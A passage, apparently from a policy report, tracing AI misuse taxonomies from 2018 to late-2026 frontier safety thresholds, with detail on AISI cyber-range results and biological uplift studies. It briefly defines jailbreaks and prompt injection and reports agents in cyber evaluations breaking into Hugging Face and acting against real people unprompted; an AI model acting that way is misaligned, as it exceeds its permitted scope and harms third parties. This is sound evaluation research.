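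A signature also does not show how strongly each author felt about each threat. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, with Clark third and Amodei last, and states that many disagreements among them remained. The workshop took place under Chatham House rules, which forbid participants to reveal who said what. The authors' later employers did not all narrow their lists in the same way. Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for manipulation.

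## Other lists and rankings of AI misuse, 2019 to 2021

The 2018 Malicious Use report described threats without ranking them. In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited 31 people to a two-day workshop to rank possible AI crimes by level of concern. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Fourteen participants were academics, seven came from companies in AI, finance and retail, and ten came from the public sector, including Britain's Home Office, National Crime Agency and National Cyber Security Centre. Nearly all worked in Britain.

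The organisers first collected examples of AI-related crime from academic papers, news reports and fiction, which they treated as a sign of current anxieties. They looked up to 15 years ahead, three times as far as the 2018 report. They also counted an act as a crime even if no law yet forbade it, because they assumed laws would adapt.

### How the UCL workshop ranked crimes

Delegates worked in groups of four to six that mixed academia, government and industry. Each group rated the crimes on four dimensions:

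- Harm: the damage to victims or society, including terror and loss of trust in institutions.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money, fear or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Defeatability: how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that the crime is difficult to defeat.

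The groups had to judge each dimension separately. When rating harm, for example, they assumed the crime had succeeded, so doubts about whether anyone could commit it did not lower the score.

The groups ranked the crimes using a simplified form of q-sorting, a method that sorts items along a rough bell curve. Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and placed them on a grid of 16 squares, with seven columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. This layout makes people concentrate on the items that stand out instead of arguing at length about the middle. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, such as drone swarms and autonomous attack drones, and averaged the scores across groups. They then standardised each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

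To combine the four dimensions, Caldwell and colleagues used this formula, where *a* is achievability, *d* defeatability, *h* harm and *p* profit:

severity = min(*a* + *d*, *h* + *p*)

The sum *a* + *d* represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and *h* + *p* represents how bad its effects would be. Because the formula takes the smaller sum, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. The organisers sorted the results into eight levels to avoid implying false precision, and grouped the levels into high, medium and low concern.

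| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disruption of AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots in criminal hands; sale of fake AI products; corruption of training data; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; denial of access to online services; tricking face recognition; market manipulation |
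| Low | Exploiting bias in algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art and music |

The paper gives the total as 18 crimes but describes 20 under these three headings. Impersonation came first overall, with high scores on all four dimensions.

Two of the categories that frontier developers and defence ministries now take very seriously ranked in the middle. Delegates thought learning-based cyberattacks, in which software probes many systems for weaknesses and then attacks them all at once, would be harmful and profitable, but they were less sure that anyone could carry them out. They thought attack drones could do great harm but were fairly easy to stop, since physical barriers protect many places. Barriers also work against driverless cars, but delegates placed these in the top group because they rated them as highly achievable. Military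 robots scored high on harm and profit, but the delegates knew little about what armies had developed in secret and recognised that their ratings were speculative.

AI-assisted stalking ranked low because delegates saw no meaningful way to do it at scale, although they considered it extremely damaging to the victim. The category also included domestic abuse and a news story about an app that Saudi men could use to track women. This was the closest the exercise came to political repression. People at a workshop on crime tend to think of the state as the police, whereas the 2018 report counted governments that used AI against their citizens as attackers.

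### What doubt does to a score

The formula penalises uncertainty about feasibility heavily. The scores in the next table are invented, and only the arithmetic follows the UCL method.

| Crime (invented scores) | *a* | *d* | *h* | *p* | *a* + *d* | *h* + *p* | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fake news | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
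| Cyberattack, feasibility in doubt | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Cyberattack, feasibility accepted | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Biological attack | −1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

In the third row, cyberattack has the highest combined harm and profit of the three crimes the delegates actually ranked, yet its severity is slightly below average because *a* + *d* is the smaller sum. If delegates become convinced that the attack is feasible and raise achievability from −0.6 to 1.2, severity rises by the same 1.8 points and cyberattack overtakes impersonation. Once achievability passes 1.6, further increases make no difference, because *h* + *p* becomes the smaller sum. (In the real exercise the scores were relative, so moving one crime up would also push others down a little.)

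The medium rank for cyberattack therefore depended largely on a judgement about the technology of 2019. Delegates could have revised that judgement without changing their view of the harm.

The last row concerns a crime that nobody at the workshop ranked. None of the ranked crimes involves a chemical or biological weapon, although delegates could add crimes to the organisers' list. One explanation is that the four working sessions covered prediction, fake content, surveillance and biometrics, and autonomous machines, none of which led naturally to biology. Lack of institutional knowledge is a weaker explanation, because the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Britain's chemical and biological defence research at Porton Down, took part, though its delegates may have worked on something else.

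The method would probably have ranked a biological attack low if someone had proposed one. In 2019 it was hard to see how AI would help a criminal make a pathogen, and under the minimum rule that doubt would have outweighed any amount of harm. The grid also limits how much harm can count, because its last column has a single square worth +3, and the worst crime gets that score whether it would kill ten people or ten million. Frontier safety frameworks start from catastrophic harm, so a crime that the UCL method would rank low can head a developer's list.

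Caldwell and colleagues were cautious about their results. They had too little data to analyse how the groups differed, and they relied on the organisers' impressions of the delegates' reasoning because nobody had systematically recorded it. They did not know how to weight the four dimensions, and doubted that profit from a terrorist attack could be compared with profit from embezzlement. Current events also influenced the delegates. During the workshop, the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI considered its text generator GPT-2 possibly too dangerous to release, which seemed to confirm that AI-written fake news was achievable. The ranking is best read as a record of what a well-informed, mostly British group feared in early 2019.

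### From lists of crimes to lists of model harms

King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, reviewed the academic literature and sorted what they found by area of criminal law: commerce and financial markets, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud, which included forgery and impersonation. To show that such crime was feasible, they cited experiments in which software wrote fraudulent messages aimed at particular social media users, and others in which trading programs learned to manipulate simulated markets.

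Sorting by legal offence brought in uses that a security expert might overlook, such as smuggling drugs with unmanned submarines. It also raised the question of who is liable when a system commits an act that no person specifically intended, which the 2018 report had largely left aside. But such a scheme has no obvious place for acts that are not established offences, which include much political propaganda and state surveillance.

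In November 2020 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* with the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro. The report separates what criminals were already doing or discussing, such as guessing passwords and defeating CAPTCHAs, from what they might do later. The future scenarios include persuasive deception on a large scale, malware that searches documents for useful information, ransomware that chooses its victims intelligently, and ways to fool face and voice recognition. A separate case study covers deepfakes, which the three organisations described as the best-known use of AI in attacks.

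Most of these scenarios involve cybercrime and fraud, as one would expect from a police agency and a company that sells protection against malware. They overlap considerably with the digital domain of the 2018 report and with the top of the UCL ranking. The Europol report gives more direct evidence of criminal interest than either of them because it draws on discussions in underground forums. But those discussions do not establish that a method works, and the report distinguishes present uses from future ones, with most of the threats still prospects.

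In 2021 two groups began with a type of model instead of a type of crime. One of them, more than a hundred researchers connected with Stanford University, wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Its section on misuse covers cases in which a model does what its makers intended, such as generating text or images, for someone who wants to cause harm. It concentrates on disinformation and deepfakes used to harass people. The researchers argue that these models improve the quality of false content, reduce its cost and make it easier to tailor to individuals. The same models might also become better at detecting harmful content.

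This is close to the spear-phishing argument of 2018. However, Brundage and colleagues imagined attackers who combined separate tools, while the Stanford researchers traced many harms to one model that only a few organisations could build. This focus on one model made it more natural to ask what the developer should do. It also narrowed the subject to what such models produced in 2021, mainly text and images, which left out drones and most other physical attacks.

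In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, listed 21 risks from language models in six areas. Most of the risks concern unintended harm, such as discrimination and false information. The area on malicious uses has four entries: cheaper and more effective disinformation, fraud and targeted manipulation, help with writing code for cyberattacks and weapons, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

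The entry on surveillance applies the 2018 argument about labour to text, since a language model could do some of the reading that once took enormous numbers of analysts. The list mentions weapons only alongside cyberattacks, in the entry on code, and has no category for chemical or biological weapons. Of the four entries, only those on disinformation and on code for cyberattacks have rough counterparts in Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework*.

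The next table compares these lists with the 2018 report. "Yes" means the category is one of a list's main headings or scenarios. A category marked "no" may still come up in passing.

| List | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons | Propaganda and persuasion | Impersonation and fraud | Surveillance and repression | Autonomous weapons and drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
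| King and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Caldwell and colleagues, 2020 | Yes, medium | No | Yes, high | Yes, high | Only as stalking, low | Yes, medium; driverless vehicles high |
| Europol and partners, 2020 | Yes | No | In part, through deepfakes | Yes | No | No |
| Stanford misuse section, 2021 | No | No | Yes | In part, through deepfakes | No | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only "weapons", in the entry on code |

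Impersonation and fraud is the only category that every list includes at least in part, and no frontier developer has a threshold for it today. All six lists omit chemical and biological weapons, the only misuse domain that seven leading developers now have in common. Lawyers, police officers and language-model researchers all left these weapons out, so the same omission in 2018 can hardly be explained by who attended one workshop.

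### The old categories in a current catalogue

Researchers kept compiling broad lists of AI risks after developers wrote their shorter ones. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for classifications of AI risk and extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sorted these into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and keep the results in a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

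One domain covers malicious actors and misuse, and its three subdomains contain all six categories in the table. The first subdomain covers disinformation, surveillance and censorship. The second covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third covers fraud, scams, blackmail, impersonation and humiliating or sexual imagery.

All but five of the 74 documents date from after 2020, so authors have kept naming the old misuses since chatbots became common. The headings are less independent, because Slattery and colleagues developed their domains by revising a 2022 version of the DeepMind list. Three of that list's four entries on malicious use survive with much of their wording, and the fourth, on surveillance, is now part of the subdomain on disinformation.

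Including a risk in a catalogue also creates no obligations, unlike including it in a frontier safety framework. A risk enters the database because someone has described it in a suitable document, so the database shows that researchers still recognise these categories as risks of AI. Finding out how much they worry about each one required asking them.

### How experts ranked the categories in 2025

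For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

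The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm within five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

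Weapons and cyberattacks ranked as the most serious form of misuse. Without additional measures, this subdomain had a mean severity of 3.49 and a 21% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). With pragmatic measures, the chance was 12%. Neither disinformation and surveillance nor fraud was among the five most severe risks. The top five included false information, but the survey used that term for errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, which is not misuse.

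The experts were also asked which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of all the experts. Concentration of power came second, and disinformation and surveillance came third with 22.1%. Fraud was again outside the top five. Political misuse therefore ranked higher as a worry than as a source of severe harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because people give more weight to prominent risks outside their own field, or because they care about something that the severity scale does not capture.

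This order is almost the reverse of the UCL ranking. In 2019, impersonation and phishing were near the top and cyberattack was in the middle, while the later experts put cyberattacks and weapons first and fraud further down. Part of the change probably reflects what AI can now do, but the two exercises also measured different things. UCL's delegates gave higher ranks to crimes that were easy to commit and profitable. The Delphi scale was designed to distinguish very bad outcomes from catastrophic ones, which UCL's grid could not do, and this favours risks that could kill large numbers of people.

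The scale may also have put fraud at a disadvantage. During pilot tests, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because estimates of cybercrime damage already exceeded the lower figure. Severe harm still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between the two levels. Fraud consists largely of many separate losses, and an expert who expected them to total tens of billions would have had trouble recording that estimate. The experts did consider the finance sector highly vulnerable to fraud.

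The survey's broad categories make its results harder to interpret. An expert who feared an engineered pandemic and another who feared attacks on power grids would both have given the category of weapons and cyberattacks a high score, and the results don't distinguish between the two fears. The results also don't show whether surveillance or propaganda accounted for the concern about political misuse. The five highest severity scores lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their exact order means little.

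The probabilities need even more caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. This tendency affects the 21% figure more than the order of the misuse categories, although the order could change too, since different specialists rated each category.

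The experts also scored how responsible different groups were for dealing with each of the 24 risks. For nearly all of the risks, developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of four or five out of five, about the same as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Agreement that developers were responsible was especially common for malicious use, which in this survey includes fraud and disinformation. Most developers have no threshold for either. They could reply that they meet their responsibility by monitoring customers and closing accounts. The survey had no question about which measures work, so it cannot show whether that is enough.

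## Cyberattack: kept, and narrowed to hacking by the model itself

Cyberattack appears in four of the six old lists, and six of the seven developers compared earlier now have a domain for it. No other category from the 2018 report carried over so directly into frontier assessment. The UCL delegates ranked cyberattack only medium in 2019 because they doubted that anyone could make learning-based attacks work. Tests in 2026 have removed most of that doubt.

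Brundage and colleagues described eight kinds of digital misuse, but OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds clearly cover only two of them.

| Digital misuse in the 2018 report | How OpenAI treats it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them | Threshold |
| Hacking that selects targets, evades detection and adapts to the victim | Threshold |
| Tailored messages and websites that trick people | No threshold |
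| Picking victims by their estimated wealth and willingness to pay | No threshold |
| Automating criminals' routine work, such as taking payments | No threshold |
| Human-like denial of service, in which many programs imitate human visitors and overwhelm a website | No threshold |
| Attacks on AI inside other products, including data poisoning (corrupting what a system learns from) | Related tests, no threshold |
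| Model extraction, or inferring a private model's parameters from its answers | Protective measures, no threshold |

In both of the surviving items, the model does a skilled hacker's work. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Both conditions describe a model working alone, whereas the 2018 report also considered software that hacks alongside people.

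This makes cyber tests different from many biology tests, in which developers try to measure how much a model helps a novice. Testers can leave people out of a cyber test because the model does the hacking alone. But a skilled criminal steering the model may achieve more than either could separately, and a test of the model alone will miss that.

Attacks on AI systems dropped out for the simpler reason that the AI is their target, and a model's skill at hacking has little to do with how easily someone can fool it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has separate chapters on robustness and thresholds. The robustness chapter covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Prompt injection differs from data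 poisoning, but both corrupt what an AI system takes in.

The current practice most similar to model extraction is unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it has strengthened its protections against this. Developers have a commercial reason to stop people copying their products, with or without a threshold.

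OpenAI's two conditions do not mention denial of service. One likely reason is that flooding a website with traffic depends more on the number of machines than on the intelligence of the software, and the site usually recovers when the flood stops. OpenAI has not given this explanation.

### Why hacking suits model testing

Testers can measure hacking directly by having a model try to break into a test computer, whereas biologists have to use written questions and other substitutes for much of the laboratory work. Success is also easy to check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and a program can then check whether the model has retrieved it.

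Security professionals were using such exercises, and rating software flaws by severity, before anyone tested language models. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, could therefore begin by adapting public challenges. AISI sorts its own tasks into four grades, from technical non-expert to expert. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded at 73% of expert tasks.

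Human working time provides a finer scale. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates each task in one set by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It used each model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

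In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which implies a little under threefold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The measure was also close to the most it could measure. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI allowed the models 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without this limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time. The doubling times are good evidence of rapid progress, but they are of little use for judging how capable the newest models are.

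### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many. Ghanem also criticised them for their lack of realism and their poor representation of defensive monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack as a whole. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and works as follows:

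1. AISI gives the model access to the network and a standard set of security-testing tools. Getting into the network in the first place is not part of the test.
2. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must explore the network, exploit weaknesses, obtain login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions.
3. The full attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones. A model that gets stuck still receives credit for the steps it has completed.
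4. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Software condenses the record of earlier work so that the model can keep going.
5. AISI repeats the test, typically ten times for recent models, and reports both the average number of steps and the number of complete attacks.

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, and it averaged 22 steps per run. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

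| Model tested in 2026 | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

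Each version had only ten runs, so the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had solved that range before. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

The Last Ones had no active defenders, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

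Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research systems, with automated protection on its machines. The designers did not plan a route through these systems. The model started without login details for the research systems and had to take administrative control of them.

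AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

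AISI calls these results a floor, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is a reasonable claim about the models' abilities, but it does not establish a floor for success in real attacks. A network configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, no human defenders responded, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the starting position and also test attacks from outside the network.

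### From High to Critical

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level, which it had not done with any earlier model.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Astra's training data might have included these flaws, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra escaped the protective sandbox of a well-secured browser and gained full control of a well-secured operating system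 from an ordinary user account.

These results are impressive but cover only one browser and one operating system, short of the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's first condition. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, was more reserved. Astra completed all of Irregular's individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of those in evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. Irregular saw a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

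Part of this disagreement is about the word "hardened", which can describe a single browser, a company network with good security tools, or a network with a trained team watching it. Zero Energy later provided independent evidence for OpenAI's second condition, since the models were given only a goal and worked out how to reach it themselves. It did not include a trained team watching the network.

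In response to the Critical level, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, tightened its monitoring and initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional classifiers are supposed to catch the requests Astra does not refuse.

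A Critical rating was no longer exceptional by 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* and placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at that level. As quoted by thezvi, OpenAI also reported that the models' resistance to jailbreaks had weakened and that it had adjusted their refusals in response.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, although an Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones. Government tests partly fill this gap because they do not depend on a developer's own list. In July, for example, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covered a model from a developer outside the seven compared earlier.

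### How well the category meets the entry rules

Cyberattack meets OpenAI's measurability requirement better than any other form of misuse, although testers have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for models. The causal pathway is also plausible. NCSC's Peter Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

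Whether the risk is "net new" depends on cost. Skilled people could already break into networks, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, so the 2018 argument about cheap labour applies here too.

Severity is harder to establish. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and agents in a separate AISI test took sustained action against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. These incidents prove that test results can carry over to the real world, but nobody had told the agents to attack those victims, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of criminal use.

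There is also evidence of deliberate attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack hit the Department for Work and Pensions and that some of the department's online services were down for days. This disruption is serious but far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

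The Frontier Model Forum bases its case on attacks that disrupt several critical systems at once, such as essential services. Such an attack could plausibly reach OpenAI's level and would be fast. Cooling Tower comes closest to testing the necessary skills, but neither it nor the other ranges measure what would happen to the people who depend on the equipment. The category's place on the list therefore depends on a reasonable extrapolation from technical ability to mass harm.

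### The objection that defenders gain as much

Finding flaws is also the first step in repairing them. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, a threshold might keep defenders from using a tool they need. There is good evidence that defenders benefit. In the final of a more recent DARPA contest, seven teams' AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* puts the cost at $152 per fix. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official named Chichester says the British government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

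But in the same contest, the systems also found 11 flaws that they did not repair, and an attacker with equally good software could find those too. A defender has to deal with all of them, because an attacker may need only one. Even a repair protects nobody until the owner installs it, and some old systems cannot accept repairs at all. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, which many small ones will struggle to do.

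Defenders may gain more if they get the tools first. In the 2018 report's ransomware scenario, large companies and some Western governments use AI to strengthen their systems a year or two before criminals adopt the same methods. Up-to-date devices mostly withstand the criminals' attack, but older phones, laptops and household gadgets do not. OpenAI is trying to give defenders a similar head start by offering Astra's advanced cyber abilities to selected testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, though it admits that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

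The objection is therefore stronger against a blanket refusal to release capable models than against a threshold that leads to staged access. But the head start may be short. Haigh, citing AISI, says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, are four to six months behind the frontier. He expects some to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. It has cautioned that its later, shorter estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps.

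## Chemical and biological weapons: absent from the early misuse lists, now central

Developers took the cyberattack category from the early misuse lists but added chemical and biological weapons themselves. Arms control and biosecurity specialists had been writing about AI and biological weapons for several years, but they worked largely apart from the people who compiled the lists.

### Arms control and biosecurity writing before 2022

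In March 2019, a few weeks after the UCL workshop on AI crime, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019), a report on combining biology with additive manufacturing (3D printing), AI and robotics. According to SIPRI's *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), *Bio Plus X* concluded that progress in these fields could open more ways to develop, produce and use biological weapons, and that the international rules against such weapons needed to adapt. SIPRI addressed its recommendations to governments, international organisations, universities, companies and amateur biologists.

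A year later, O'Brien and Nelson (2020), in *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, started from the problem that uncertainties multiply when technologies merge. They applied three existing risk-assessment frameworks to examples from both fields, found strengths and gaps in each, and proposed a hybrid. In slides on the website of the United Nations disarmament office, Pauwels (2021) described hackers who break into automated laboratories, steal or alter the data used to make drugs, or tamper with AI systems. These attacks target biology through a computer network, so they would probably have appeared under cyberattack in a misuse list.

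*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) appeared less than three months after the Malicious Use report. Unlike the misuse lists, it started from the worst outcomes, and it sorted possible disasters by how powerful the AI system would have to be.

The misuse lists probably left out biology mainly because their compilers looked for work that software could take over from people. The labour required had limited phishing, propaganda, surveillance and drone attacks. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, and the AI of 2018 supplied none of these. The programs that did help biologists were specialised tools for trained scientists and seemed to offer little to an ordinary criminal. Biosecurity specialists tended to treat AI as one of several emerging technologies.

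### How the category entered model assessment

Three developments in 2022 and 2023 brought these weapons into AI policy. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used machine learning to search for new drugs, published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They had changed a program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but the researchers did not make any of them.

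The second development was the testing of GPT-4. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to test, among other things, whether it could help someone obtain unconventional weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own to obtain such weapons, but that it could change the information available to someone seeking them, compared with a search engine.

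The first developer frameworks followed within months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, dates the original policy to 19 September 2023 and names CBRN weapons among the capabilities that call for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made CBRN one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Secretary of Defense to arrange a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks.

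Urbina's program was a specialised tool used by experts, whereas GPT-4 answered anyone's questions in plain language. Developers built their thresholds mainly around systems like GPT-4, which is why their threat models came to centre on novices.

Specialised tools have kept improving. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. A relatively small model can do this, so a framework that covers only the largest general-purpose models may miss it, just as it would miss the drone attack in the 2018 report.

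### How researchers measure uplift

The simplest measure of uplift is a ratio. If *p*₀ is the share of people who complete a task with ordinary tools and *p*₁ is the share who complete it with a model as well, then

*r* = *p*₁ / *p*₀

A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubled the success rate. Researchers can estimate *r* only with a control group, and the result depends on what they count as success.

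In the cheapest tests, a model answers questions written by experts. These tests have no human participants, and therefore no control group, so they cannot show whether a beginner would know what to ask, spot a wrong answer or carry out the physical work.

A second type of study gives people written or computer-based tasks. In February 2026 Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the data company Scale AI, and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested whether novices with language models do better than novices with only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked through question sets over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, typically one each. The eight sets of tasks included tests in virology and molecular biology. This design includes the human user,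 but participants do all the work on a screen.

Planning exercises have the same limitation. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a biological attack on paper and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. Even if they had found one, a better plan would not necessarily have led to a working weapon.

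### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical work directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory without guidance for four hours a day, five days a week.

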